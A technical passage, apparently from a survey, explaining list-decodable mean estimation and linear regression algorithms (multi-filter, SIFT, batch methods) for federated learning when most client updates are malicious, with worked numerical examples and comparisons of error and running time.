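The packing argument proves that a short, accurate list exists, but it doesn't provide an efficient way to compute one. Examining every group of updates that might be the honest one takes exponential time. Returning a few updates picked at random is faster, and with α = 0.2, fifteen picks include at least one honest update 96% of the time. But an honest update typically lies about σ√d from the true gradient. For the image classifier, that distance is 1,145σ, while the best possible error at this α is of order 2.2σ.

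The method of Charikar and colleagues runs in polynomial time and comes close to the best error, but it relies on the ellipsoid method, a general convex optimisation procedure that is far too slow for large problems. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Kongsgaard, 2020) gave the first algorithm for bounded covariance that might be practical. Its multi-filter repeatedly removes suspicious points or splits the data into overlapping subsets. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* had earlier developed this idea for Gaussian honest data.

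### What a small variance proves

Suppose a fifth of a set of updates are honest, and their mean is a distance D from the mean of the whole set. Along the line between the two means, the honest updates alone contribute at least 0.2 × D² to the variance. If the variance is at most 5σ² in every direction, D is therefore at most 5σ. The server can then output the mean of the whole set and be within 5σ of the honest mean, without knowing which four fifths of the updates are fake. In general, if a share β of the set is honest and no direction has a variance above λ, the two means are at most √(λ/β) apart.

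The server can check all directions at once by finding the direction of greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Power iteration gives a good approximation to this eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix. The server doesn't have to write out the matrix, because it can do each multiplication with a pass or two over the data. With m updates of d numbers each, the computation takes roughly md operations.

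If the variance is too large in the direction where it is greatest, some group of points must be stretching the set in that direction. When most updates are honest, the server can project the updates onto that direction, which turns each one into a single number, and take the median. The honest mean must be close to the median, so the server can remove points far from it. When most updates are fake, the median may fall in the middle of a group of fakes, and removing everything far from it could remove all the honest updates.

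### Filtering and splitting

The multi-filter deals with this by keeping several versions of the dataset. In each version, every update has a weight between 0 and 1. At the start there is one version, in which all weights are 1. If we measure distances in units of σ, the algorithm treats each version as follows:

1. Project the updates onto the direction of greatest variance.
2. Find the interval that leaves out α/8 of the weight at each end, and double its width.
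3. If the variance inside the doubled interval is below a threshold of order log²(2/α), look at the variance of the whole version. If that is below twice the threshold, output the weighted mean. Otherwise, a few remote points are to blame, so reduce their weights.
4. If the variance inside the doubled interval is above the threshold, split the version into two overlapping ones.

The algorithm drops any version whose total weight falls below αm/2, because the honest updates alone should weigh more than that.

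When the algorithm filters in step 3, each point loses weight in proportion to its squared distance from the original interval. If the farthest point is 100 units outside the interval, it loses all its weight. A point 50 units outside loses a quarter of its weight, and a point 1 unit outside loses a ten-thousandth. The honest mean must lie inside the interval or close to it, since otherwise too many honest updates would lie beyond one end, so most honest updates lose almost no weight. With Gaussian data, the algorithm could delete everything well outside the interval, because honest updates would almost never be there. Bounded covariance allows some honest updates to be far out, so reducing weights gradually is safer.

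To split a version, the algorithm chooses a position t and a margin R. One new version keeps the points above t − R and the other keeps the points below t + R, so both contain the points within R of t. If the honest mean is above t, the upper version loses only honest updates that are more than R below the honest mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, these make up at most 2/R² of the honest weight. If the honest mean is below t, the same bound holds for the lower version. The algorithm keeps both versions, so at least one of them satisfies the bound wherever the honest mean is.

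Small losses could still add up over many rounds. The algorithm therefore accepts a split only if each new version removes at least 48·log₂(2/α)/R² of the total weight. In the version that suits the honest updates, those updates lose weight at most 1/(24·log₂(2/α)) times as fast as the whole version. For α = 0.2, this is about one eightieth as fast. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove the same ratio for the filtering step. A version's weight can halve only about log₂(2/α) times before the algorithm discards it, which limits the total weight the honest updates can lose. Along at least one sequence of filters and splits, the honest updates keep three quarters of their weight to the end. The version on that sequence never becomes light enough to discard, so it must eventually produce a mean.

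Because the variance threshold contains a logarithm, the error is of order σ·log(1/α)/√α, which is larger than the best possible order by a factor of log(1/α).

### Two splits in numbers

Suppose 100 updates, projected onto their direction of greatest variance, form three groups: 40 near −100, 20 near 0 and 40 near 100. Each group has a standard deviation of 1. With α = 0.2, 20 of the updates are honest, and any of the three groups could contain them. The variance is about 8,000, which we assume is above the threshold.

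A cut at 0 with no overlap would split the middle group, and if that group were honest, each half would keep only about ten honest updates. With t = 0 and R = 90, one version instead keeps everything above −90 (the middle and right groups), and the other keeps everything below 90 (the left and middle groups). Each version has 60 updates, and every group is intact in at least one of them. Each version drops 40% of the weight, more than the required 48 × 3.32/90², or about 2%.

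The version with the middle and right groups still has a variance of more than 2,000, so the algorithm splits it again. With t = 50 and R = 40, the required drop is 10%. The split separates the groups completely, into 20 updates near 0 and 40 near 100. The version with the left and middle groups splits in the same way. If the variance is now small in every direction, the algorithm stops and outputs four means, close to −100, 0, 0 and 100. The middle group appears twice because it was in both versions after the first split.

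Half of the updates in each group of 40 may be fake. The group near 100 has variance 1, so if half of its updates are honest, the distance between their mean and the group's mean is at most √(λ/β) = √(1/0.5) ≈ 1.4.

### The limit on the number of versions

Overlapping splits could produce very many versions. When α = 0.2, the cut-off of αm/2 is a tenth of the data. If each new version kept 90% of its parent's weight, the versions could stay above that cut-off through 21 rounds of splitting, and by then there would be about two million of them.

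The algorithm prevents this by accepting a split into S₁ and S₂ only if |S₁|² + |S₂|² ≤ |S|², where |S| is the total weight of version S. Two equal versions can then each keep at most 71% of the weight. If one keeps 95%, the other can keep at most 31%. In the example, the first split passes because 60² + 60² = 7,200, which is less than 100² = 10,000.

Splitting never increases the sum of the squared weights, and filtering reduces it, so the sum over all versions never exceeds m². Every surviving version weighs at least αm/2 and so contributes at least α²m²/4 to the sum. At most 4/α² versions can therefore survive. For α = 0.2 the limit is 100 versions, however many rounds the algorithm takes. In the example, the squared weights of the four final versions sum to 4,000, well below m² = 10,000.

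The algorithm can't get stuck, because a version with no acceptable split can't be widely spread. Suppose no split is acceptable, and consider a point to the right of the median with a share γ of the weight beyond it. The required drop determines the margin R for a cut there. If the cut fails the condition on squares, the share of the weight beyond a point 2R closer to the median must exceed √γ. Repeating this move raises the share from 0.0001, for example, to more than 0.01, then more than 0.1, then more than 0.31, and the fourth move passes the median. The moves get shorter as the share grows, so the first one covers most of the distance. The original point is therefore within a distance of order √(log(2/α)/γ) of the median, which means that the weight beyond a distance s from the median falls at least as fast as log(2/α)/s². This limits the variance inside the doubled interval to order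 log²(2/α), which is the threshold in step 3, so the algorithm can filter or stop instead of splitting.

Each filter or split sets at least one more weight to zero in every version it produces, so there are at most m rounds. There are at most about 1/α² versions at a time, and each step takes time of about md, so the total time is of order m²d/α², ignoring logarithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues expect far fewer rounds on typical data, as in earlier experiments with similar filters for an honest majority.

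They also believe that a power just above 1 could replace the squares. With a power of 1.1, the limit for α = 0.2 would fall from 100 versions to 12. But the versions could overlap less, because two equal versions could each keep only 53% of the weight.

### Pruning the list

The multi-filter can return up to 4/α² means, but only about 1/α are necessary. To shorten the list, the server goes through the means in any order and keeps each one that is at least a constant times σ·log(1/α)/√α away from all those it has already kept. This distance is of the same order as the error. If the server discards the accurate mean, it must have kept another within this distance, so the error grows by at most a constant factor. In the example, this removes one of the two means near 0.

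The packing argument limits how many means can remain. The weights in the version that produced each mean add up to at least αm/2. Because that version has small variance, little of its weight is far from its mean in any given direction, so versions with well-separated means barely overlap. There can therefore be at most 4/α such versions.

Pruning compares each mean with those already kept, which takes time of order d/α³. Compared with the filtering, this is cheap.

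### Removing one candidate at a time

In the same year, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues eliminated the quadratic dependence on m with an algorithm that finds one candidate at a time. They start from a slow procedure in which the server looks for the most compact group of at least about αm/2 updates, meaning the one with the smallest variance in its widest direction. The server adds the group's mean to the list, removes the group and repeats. Two compact groups with distant means cannot overlap much, so removing a group that gives a bad candidate discards few honest updates.

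Suppose α = 0.2 and the dataset has a total weight of 10, of which 2 is honest. Each round removes a weight of 1. If a round's candidate is far from the true mean, at most 0.1 of the removed weight is honest. After nine such rounds, a weight of 1 would remain, but at least 1.1 of it would have to be honest, which is impossible. At least one of ten rounds must therefore produce an accurate candidate.

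Finding the most compact group exactly is a hard optimisation problem, so the fast version searches for a good centre instead. For any centre ν, it chooses the αm updates with the smallest total spread around ν in their 1/α widest directions. This total often approximates the squared distance from ν to the true mean, and the server can then use it to move to a better centre. The total can be much too low if the attacker has placed fakes near ν, but then the chosen updates nearest to ν are mostly fake, and the server can safely remove them.

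To find a better centre, the algorithm projects the updates onto the 1/α directions in which the chosen group is widest and tries a few of the projected updates at random as the new centre. In so few dimensions, a random honest update is usually close enough to the honest mean to improve the centre. The algorithm continues as long as each move at least halves the objective, which takes about log d moves. The error is of the best possible order, σ/√α. The running time is nearly linear in md but grows with a high power of 1/α. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) puts that power at six or higher and suggests that a tighter analysis would reduce it to about four.

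### Finding a small subspace

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* makes fuller use of the accuracy of random updates in a few dimensions. A random honest update has an error of about σ√d in d dimensions, so in 1/α dimensions its error is about σ/√α, which is the best possible order. The algorithm, SIFT, therefore looks for a subspace of about 1/α dimensions such that the mean of the filtered data is accurate in every direction outside it. It then finds all the candidates at once by clustering inside the subspace.

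The subspace needs about 1/α dimensions because the data may consist of 1/α distant groups, each lying in a different direction. SIFT reduces the weights of updates until only about 1/α directions have a large variance. To decide which updates to penalise, it scores each one by its distance from the mean in those directions, after rescaling the directions to have equal variance. Without the rescaling, one very distant group would determine all the scores, and that group might be the honest one.

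If the total weight starts at 1, this scoring keeps the honest weight at or above α times the square root of the remaining total, so the guaranteed honest share grows as the algorithm removes weight. For example, suppose α = 0.2 and the algorithm has removed three quarters of the weight. The honest updates then still have a weight of at least 0.2 × √0.25 = 0.1, which is 40% of what remains, up from 20% at the start.

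SIFT can still take m rounds, because on some datasets it removes only one update per round. A faster version, FastSIFT, combines information from many directions in each round, so the number of rounds grows only with powers of logarithms. Its running time is about md/α + 1/α⁶. A variant avoids the second term, but its error is larger by a factor of √log(1/α). The time md/α is roughly the time needed to find the 1/α directions of greatest variance, which is called principal component analysis (PCA).

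### Avoiding the subspace

*Clustering Mixture Models in Almost-Linear Time via List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) improved on the running time of PCA by returning to the multi-filter and its one-dimensional projections. That running time had seemed a natural limit, because PCA was also the slowest part of the best algorithms for separating a mixture into its groups.

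The original multi-filter can be slow because a single remote point may determine the direction of greatest variance. The algorithm then spends one round on that point and the next round on another. The new version draws random directions, favouring all those with large variance, so one round can deal with many outliers and the number of rounds grows only with a power of log d.

Each round may still have to process 1/α versions. If each version assigned a weight to every update, a round would again take about md/α time. The new algorithm therefore keeps subsets of the updates instead of weights, and it drops updates at random where the older one would reduce their weights. At the start, it projects one set of m updates. Near the end, it may project 1/α sets, but each contains only about αm updates, so a round still takes close to md time.

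The running time is of order m^(1+ε₀)·d for any fixed ε₀ above zero. The error is σ·log(1/α)/√α, the same as for the original multi-filter. For separating mixtures, this was the first speed improvement in nearly two decades. It matters most when there are many groups, because the older methods slow down in proportion to the number of groups. Image collections, for example, can have hundreds or thousands of classes.

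The table compares the algorithms for d = 1,000, m = d/α and ε₀ = 0.1. The running times omit constants and logarithmic factors and use a sixth power for the descent method, so they show how running time grows but do not predict how long a particular computer would take.

| Algorithm | Order of the error | Running time | Steps at α = 0.2 | Steps at α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-filter (2020) | σ·log(1/α)/√α | m²d/α² | 6 × 10¹¹ | 10¹⁷ |
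| Descent, one candidate at a time (2020) | σ/√α | md/α⁶ | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| FastSIFT (2020) | σ/√α | md/α + 1/α⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 10¹² |
| FastSIFT, faster variant (2020) | σ·√(log(1/α)/α) | md/α | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ |
| Fast multi-filter (2021) | σ·log(1/α)/√α | m^(1+ε₀)·d | 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ |

When a fifth of the clients are honest, FastSIFT has the best order of error and takes little more time than the fastest method. When only 1% are honest, the almost-linear method is thousands of times faster than FastSIFT, though its error bound has an extra factor of log(1/α), which is 4.6 here.

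### What higher moments gain

All of these algorithms rely on variance, and variance alone cannot bring the error below order σ/√α, even if the honest updates are Gaussian. Suppose 1% of the updates are honest and their mean is 10 standard deviations from the rest. They add only 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance, so the set looks hardly wider than a single honest group. But they add 0.01 × 10⁴ = 100 to the fourth moment (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean), which is 3 for a standard Gaussian, so a test of the fourth moment would easily detect them.

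*List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* uses this to build multi-filters from polynomials of degree s instead of projections onto a line. These filters use moments up to 2s and reduce the error to about α^(−1/(2s)). For α = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 10 with s = 1, 3.2 with s = 2 and 2.2 with s = 3. The best possible error for a short list is about 2.1 on the same scale, so most of the gain comes from moving from variance (s = 1) to fourth moments (s = 2).

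The difficulty is telling whether a polynomial's variance is abnormally large. The variance of a Gaussian along a line doesn't depend on its mean, but the variance of a squared coordinate does. If x is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 1, the variance of x² is 2 + 4μ². This is 2 when μ = 0 and 102 when μ = 5. A large variance in the data could therefore come from fakes or from a wrong guess at the mean, which the server is trying to find. The 2017 algorithm breaks each polynomial into simpler pieces and evaluates them on randomly chosen updates, one variable at a time. If the size of a piece jumps at some stage, the algorithm can use that piece to filter or split the data. If none jumps, the variance on the honest data is bounded. This procedure depends on special properties of Gaussian distributions.

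The amount of data and the running time grow as d to a power of order s. The algorithm works with matrices that have about dˢ rows and columns. For d = 1,000, such a matrix has 10¹² entries when s = 2 and 10¹⁸ when s = 3. Taking s of order log(1/α) reduces the error to about log^(3/2)(1/α), but the running time is then (d/α)^O(log(1/α)), which grows faster than any polynomial in d and 1/α.

Some of this complexity is probably unavoidable. The paper proves a lower bound for statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of functions of the data, not individual data points. Most known methods fit this description. To reach an error of order α^(−1/s), such an algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or answers accurate to about d^(−Ω(s)), where Ω(s) means at least a constant times s. Estimating an average that accurately requires a number of samples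 that grows as d to a power of order s.

### Filtering differences between updates

In later work on sparse means (2022), Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the problem of the unknown mean by subtracting updates from one another in pairs. The difference between two honest updates has mean zero whatever the true gradient is, so the server knows where honest differences should be centred. When α = 0.2, about 4% of the pairs consist of two honest updates.

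The algorithm filters the differences until their higher moments are small. Checking the moments directly in every direction seems computationally infeasible, so the algorithm searches for an algebraic proof that they are small, one that writes the allowed bound minus the moment as a sum of squares. If there is no such proof, the search yields a polynomial that is much larger on the data than on honest differences, and the algorithm discards each difference with probability proportional to the polynomial's value on it. Most of the discarded differences involve a fake. This method works for any distribution whose moments have such proofs, including Gaussians and many others.

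The algorithm must still turn the surviving differences into a list of means. In the example with groups near −100, 0 and 100, differences within each group are small, so pairs from all three survive. The algorithm links the two updates in each surviving pair. It then picks an update at random, gathers the updates linked to it, and removes some until any two that remain are linked to many of the same updates. It outputs the mean of those that remain. When α = 0.2, the starting update is honest one time in five, and an honest start has a good chance of leading to an accurate mean. The algorithm repeats this process about 1/α times to produce the list.

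The method is designed for sparse means, which have at most k non-zero coordinates. It needs about (k·log d)^O(t)/α updates, where t is the order of the moments, so the number grows with k and only slowly with d. The error is (1/α)^O(1/t), and the running time is polynomial in m·dᵗ. For Gaussian data, a t of order log(1/α) achieves the best possible order of error, √log(1/α), but the running time is again more than polynomial. A federated server could benefit from the smaller data requirement only if the true gradient had few non-zero coordinates.

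In 2025, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* improved accuracy by allowing longer lists, which can bring the error as close to zero as desired for Gaussian data. Its algorithm begins with a short list from the 2022 method. It then filters the data with Hermite polynomials, whose averages under a Gaussian are easy to calculate, until it finds a low-dimensional subspace close to every possible mean. As in SIFT, it searches for candidates inside that subspace. It then prunes them, and the packing theorem bounds the length of the remaining list. This approach avoids searching for sum-of-squares proofs, which would have been hard to adapt because the packing theorem relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality.

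## What changes when each client holds many samples?

Averaging each client's gradient over n samples reduces the error by a factor of √n, but for some problems the gain is much larger. For example, linear regression with a malicious majority seems computationally infeasible when each client provides one sample, but polynomial-time algorithms exist when each provides a few dozen.

### The batch model

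Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, introduced a model in which each client supplies a batch of n samples. They had federated learning in mind, and their example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people type after a given phrase. One person types too little to learn this from, so the server has to pool data from many people, some of whom may be trying to sabotage the suggestions. The samples in a genuine batch all come from the same distribution, or nearly the same one. The samples in a bad batch can be anything, and the attacker may choose them after seeing the genuine ones.

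Having many samples per client helps the server because the attacker cannot scatter fakes among the genuine clients' samples. Suppose people type a certain word after a phrase either 50% or 60% of the time, and the server wants to know which. If the samples arrive singly, an attacker who supplies one in eleven can make the two cases look identical. The attacker always sends the word in the 50% case and never sends it in the 60% case, so the server sees it in 6/11 of the samples either way. If the samples instead arrive in batches of 100, genuine batches contain the word about 50 times in one case and about 60 times in the other, give or take 5. These counts overlap much less, so the attacker would need about 41% of the batches to make the cases look identical.

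When a small fraction ε of the batches is bad and each batch holds n samples, the best possible error is of order ε/√n, compared with ε for single samples. Differences between genuine clients add an error that no amount of data removes. Qiao and Valiant's algorithms take exponential time and assume that ε is below 1/900. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that comes within a logarithmic factor of the best error, and a version that hides any one person's whole batch. Both still assume that few batches are corrupt.

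When most clients are malicious, the learner still needs to output a list even if each client holds a batch of samples, because the attacker can invent whole batches that fit a different answer. Qiao and Valiant left this case open and suggested list-decodable learning as one way to approach it.

### Regression from single samples

In linear regression, each sample is a pair (x, y), where x is a vector of d inputs and y is a number. For genuine samples, y = w*·x plus noise of standard deviation σ, and the server has to find the vector w*.

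Treating linear regression as mean estimation can give a large error. If the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, the product yx has mean w*, the vector we are looking for, so the server could apply a list-decodable mean estimator to these products. But their standard deviation is at least of order |w*|, so an estimator that uses only variance has an error of order |w*|/√α. For α = 0.2 this is about 2.2|w*|, which is worse than guessing that w* is zero.

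*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression* proves that, with unlimited computing time, about d/α³ samples are enough for a list of order 1/α and an error of order σ√log(1/α)/α. The known efficient methods need far more samples. An algorithm that Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari published in 2019 uses (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) samples and (d/α)^O(1/α⁸) time. At α = 0.2, 1/α⁴ is 625 and 1/α⁸ is 390,625. Both bounds are polynomial in d for fixed α, but the exponents are too large for any computer to run the algorithm.

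The lower bound in the same paper suggests that a power of d that grows with 1/α is unavoidable, at least for statistical query algorithms. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1, receives only the function's average to within a set tolerance, and can use the answer to choose its next function. The class includes methods based on eigenvectors or higher moments, and many forms of local search.

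Suppose w* has length at most 1, σ is at most α, and the algorithm must list a vector within 1/4 of w*. In high dimensions, the algorithm must then do at least one of three things: ask a number of queries exponential in a power of d, return a list of similar size, or ask for an average so precise that estimating it takes about σ·d^Ω(1/√α) samples.

In the proof, the attacker uses fake samples to hide w*. Among genuine samples with a given value of y, the inputs look like an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except along w*, where they cluster around a point proportional to y. The attacker adds fakes with the same y so that the mixture matches the low-order moments of an ordinary Gaussian along w*. The number of matching moments grows as a power of 1/α. To detect the difference, an algorithm has to estimate a higher moment without knowing which of exponentially many directions to examine.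 Large values of y need a greater share of fakes, but genuine samples rarely have such values, so the overall share of fakes stays within the limit of 1 − α.

The malicious data make the problem harder. If there is no attacker and the data come in equal shares from k well-separated linear models, a statistical query algorithm exists whose complexity grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in k.

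This is evidence of hardness, but it doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails. The exponent in the lower bound is also much smaller than the algorithm's, at order 1/√α compared with 1/α⁴. Ignoring constants, these are 10 and 100 million when α = 0.01.

### Why averaging within a batch helps

*Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches* (Das, Jain and colleagues, 2022) avoids the large exponent by using one average gradient per client. At a trial vector w, the gradient of the squared error on one sample is (w·x − y)x. For genuine samples with the inputs described above, the mean of this gradient is w − w*, which gives the distance and direction of w from the true vector w*.

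Suppose α = 0.2, σ = 1, and the server has found a vector w that is wrong by 10, but at which the average gradient over all clients is zero. The honest gradients average 10 in the direction of the error, so their distance from the overall average contributes 0.2 × 10² = 20 to the variance of the gradients in that direction. But if the inputs are Gaussian, a gradient from one genuine sample already has a variance of 201 there, so a contribution of 20 does not stand out. Averaging over 100 samples per client reduces the honest variance to about 2 and leaves the 20 unchanged, so the server can tell that the clients do not all agree and start separating them.

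More generally, an error of size D adds αD² to the variance, while honest clients have a variance of order (σ² + D²)/n. If n is well below 1/α, the honest variance is larger than αD² for every D, so the server cannot detect the error. If n is well above 1/α, the server can detect any error much larger than σ/√(nα).

As in the original multi-filter, the algorithm reweights or splits versions of the data, but each weight now belongs to a whole batch. It treats each version as follows:

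1. Find a vector w at which the weighted average of the clients' clipped gradients is close to zero.
2. For each batch, compute the average size of the prediction error |w·x − y|. If these averages vary too much between batches, apply the multi-filter to them.
3. Otherwise, find the direction in which the batches' clipped gradients vary most. If the variance there is too large for honest clients, apply the multi-filter in that direction.
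4. If both tests pass, add w to the list.

Clipping means the server treats any prediction error larger than a limit κ as if its size were κ. Without clipping, the variance bound for honest clients would require at least on the order of d² samples, because it has to hold at every w the algorithm might reach. With clipping, on the order of d samples are enough when n and α are fixed. But κ has to be of the same order as |w − w*| + σ. If κ is much smaller, the gradients may be small even when w is far from w*, and if it is much larger, the saving in samples disappears. The server does not know |w − w*|, so it estimates this distance from the average prediction errors, and step 2 ensures that fakes haven't distorted the estimate.

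The guarantee requires n to be at least a constant times log²(2/α)/α. For α = 0.2, this is about 27 samples per client, ignoring the constant. The multi-filter again returns at most 4/α² vectors, or 100 when α = 0.2. One of them is within σ/√(nα) of w*, up to constants and a logarithm. With one sample per client, any algorithm that returns a short list has an error of at least order σ/(α√log(1/α)), even with unlimited data, so the multi-sample guarantee is better for large enough n.

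At the smallest permitted batch size, the server still needs on the order of d/α² genuine clients, and therefore d/α³ clients in total. For α = 0.2, this is about 125 clients per model coefficient.

### Why the server cannot make its own batches

A server with only single samples could form batches by grouping them at random, but a group of n samples is entirely genuine with probability αⁿ. For α = 0.2 and groups of five, that is about one group in 3,000, so the resulting batch problem is much harder than the original problem. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) argues that a fast algorithm for batches of far fewer than log(1/α) samples would, through random grouping, also give a fast algorithm for single samples, which the statistical query bound makes unlikely.

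*List-Decodable Regression via Expander Sketching* (Pourali, Hashemian and Ardeshir-Larijani, 2025) nevertheless claims to create usable batches by assigning single samples to buckets at random. Its theorem cannot be right as stated, because it gives a list of order 1/α whose error shrinks to zero as the number of samples grows, which contradicts the proven minimum error for short lists. The argument also requires many buckets to have plenty of genuine samples and only a few fakes. Random assignment doesn't favour genuine samples, so when α = 0.2 a bucket receives an average of four fakes for each genuine one.

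### Smaller batches through higher moments

The requirement that n exceed 1/α comes from using only the variance. Diakonikolas and colleagues reduced the required n to about α^(−δ), for any fixed δ > 0, by using higher moments. They average the products yx within each batch and apply a list-decodable mean estimator that searches for sum-of-squares proofs that the moments are small. If n is large enough, one of the candidates differs from w* by at most half the length of w*.

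For each candidate ŵ, the server then replaces every label y with y − ŵ·x, which leaves a new regression problem whose answer is w* − ŵ. Suppose there is one input, w* = 8 and the candidate is 5. A sample with x = 2 and y = 16.1 gets the new label 6.1, and the slope still to be found is 3. Because the remaining vector is shorter, the products are less noisy and the next estimate is more accurate. If w* is at most 1,000σ long, about ten rounds of halving reduce the error to the order of σ, and a final round divides it by a factor that depends on n.

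Every candidate produces a list of its own, so the server has to prune after each round. Diakonikolas and colleagues do this by comparing how well the candidates predict the labels. Checking whether enough of the averaged products lie close to a candidate would be too weak a test, because their spread depends on the length of w*. The server keeps a candidate if it can find a set of batches, with a total weight of at least 0.9αm, that the candidate fits better than each distant rival does, with few exceptions. For each such rival, the exceptions may carry at most a fraction α/20 of the set's weight, which is 1% when α = 0.2.

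The test ignores nearby rivals because two good candidates could otherwise eliminate each other. If the list contains 7.9 and 8.1 when the truth is 8, each may fit about half of the honest batches better, and neither would pass. A rival far from 7.9 must also be far from 8, so 7.9 fits nearly all honest batches better than the rival does. A whole batch rarely fits the wrong vector by luck, though a single sample might.

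The same test limits the length of the list. Each batch can support only one of two distant candidates, so the sets of batches supporting them barely overlap. As in the packing argument, at most about 4/α candidates that are far from one another can therefore survive. The server then thins out survivors that are close together, as it does when pruning a list of means.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The number k sets how many moments the newer algorithm uses, and δ is 6/k.

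| Method | Samples per client, n | List size | Error | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single samples, unlimited computing | 1 | 1/α | σ/α | d/α³ |
| Single samples, 2019 algorithm | 1 | 1/α | σ/α | (d/α)^O(1/α⁴) |
| Das and colleagues | 1/α | 1/α² | σ/√(nα) | d/α³ |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues | k²·α^(−6/k) | 1/α | kσ·α^(−3/k)/√n | (kd)^O(k)/α + 1/α³ |

The newer method reduces the batch size only when very few clients are honest. For α = 0.2 and k = 5, the expression k²·α^(−6/k) is about 170, compared with 27 for the older method. With one honest client in 10,000 and k = 12, it is about 14,000, compared with nearly a million. These comparisons are rough because both expressions omit constants. The number of clients required is a greater obstacle, since the proof's bound contains the factor (4kd)^(8k), which is more than 10³⁵⁰ for k = 12 and only 100 inputs.

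The newer theorem also has stronger assumptions. The inputs must be uncorrelated with equal variance, bounds on their higher moments must have sum-of-squares proofs, and the noise must be Gaussian. Das and colleagues allow correlated inputs and heavy-tailed noise. They also let the attacker see the genuine batches before choosing the fakes, whereas in the newer model the fakes come from a fixed distribution.

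### How a client finds its own entry

An honest client with many samples can identify the correct entry on the list, which the server cannot do from the batches alone. The client can rely on its own data, so it can hold back some samples before the server builds the list and then check which entry predicts them best. This does not work with one sample per client, because a client that contributes its only sample has none left for the check.

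*Linear Regression using Heterogeneous Data Batches* (Jain, Sen and colleagues, 2023) works out how many samples this takes. Its procedure repeatedly takes two entries, w and w′, that are far apart and uses the client's fresh samples to eliminate one. It computes the average gradient at w and multiplies it by w − w′. Suppose w = 8 and w′ = 2, in one dimension, with an input of variance 1. If 8 is correct, the gradient averages 0 and so does the product. If 2 is correct, the gradient averages 6 and the product averages 36. The procedure sets the cut-off at a quarter of the squared distance between the entries, which is 9 here. It takes the median over several groups of samples so that a few unusual samples cannot decide the result.

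If one of the list's L entries is within b of w*, a client can find an entry of similar accuracy with probability at least 1 − p, using on the order of max(1, σ²/b²)·log(L/p) samples. This number does not depend on the dimension d, whereas learning w* from scratch takes at least about d samples. It also grows slowly with the list size. For p = 0.01, going from five entries to 100 raises the logarithm from 6.2 to 9.2, so the client needs about 50% more samples.

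In simulations with 100 inputs, Jain and colleagues used an even simpler rule, choosing the entry with the smallest error on a new batch of four or eight samples. This rule worked better than the pairwise procedure.

Clients of different kinds can also use the list to find different models. Jain and colleagues assume that clients belong to subgroups, each with its own w*, and their list contains an accurate entry for every large enough subgroup that follows a linear model. Because they don't allow for adversarial batches, they need less data per client. Most clients need only two samples, and a smaller number need about 1/√α. In the simulations, each subgroup they wanted to recover had a sixteenth of the clients, and the server used about 200,000 batches of two samples and 256 batches of 4 to 32 samples.

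The samples in each two-sample batch are independent, so when the server multiplies the gradient from one by the gradient from the other, the noise cancels on average. The server combines many such products to find a subspace of at most about 1/α dimensions that contains nearly all of the subgroup's average gradient. The server then picks one of the larger batches at random, finds others whose gradients are similar within that subspace, and uses them to take a step of gradient descent. Repeating this from enough random starting batches produces the list.

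### From linear regression to federated training

All these guarantees are for linear models, in which the average honest gradient is zero only at the right answer. A neural network's loss can have many points with zero gradient, so a small variance there wouldn't show that the model is accurate.

The algorithms also give the server more information than it has in federated learning, because they assume it holds every client's samples, or can at least compute their gradients at any vector. The method of Das and colleagues may run its filter on the order of m/α² times, often at a new w. If the samples stayed on the phones, the server would have to request another gradient from each client for each new w. A malicious client could then send gradients that no single dataset would produce, but the theorem assumes that each fake batch is a fixed set of arbitrary samples.

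## Why can a list-decodable estimator not simply replace the averaging step?

A federated server averages the clients' updates once per round. A list-decodable mean estimator takes the same input and tolerates a malicious majority, but its guarantee covers only one estimate. Training needs a long series of estimates, each at a model that depends on the earlier ones.

The difficulty is in finding the accurate candidate at each step. If the server could always pick it, training would go well. Suppose the loss is strongly convex with constant c, meaning that it curves upwards at least as sharply as c|w|²/2 in every direction. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) gives a bound implying that gradient descent ends within about 2Δ/c of the best model if every gradient estimate is within Δ of the true gradient. The errors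 do not accumulate, because each step also shrinks the remaining distance to the best model.

### Candidates multiply

With α = 0.2 and L = 5, the first round gives five candidate gradients and so five possible models. The true gradient differs at each model, so the server needs new updates for all five, and each set produces five more candidates. After T rounds there are L^T models, or 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 after ten rounds. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe the same exponential growth in their work on batch regression.

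In the tenth round alone, every client would have to send a gradient for each of 1,953,125 models. A phone uploading at 1 MB per second would need nearly four months to send them for the image classifier, whose updates are 5.2 MB each. The attacker can keep branches from ending at the same model by changing the fake steps every round. If the five candidate steps were identical in every round, their order would not matter and ten rounds would give only 1,001 different models.

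Choosing one candidate at random each round avoids the growth, but the chance of ten correct choices in a row is one in 9,765,625. A single wrong step can also be large enough to undo all earlier progress. (A server with trusted data can make a better choice.)

### More clients than parameters

The guarantees also require the number of updates in each round to grow at least like d/α, which is large even for one of the simplest models in use, a logistic-regression classifier. If it sorts 28×28-pixel images into 62 classes, it has 784 pixel weights and a constant term for each class, so d = 62 × 785 = 48,670. At α = 0.4, d/α is 121,675 clients per round, ignoring constant factors.

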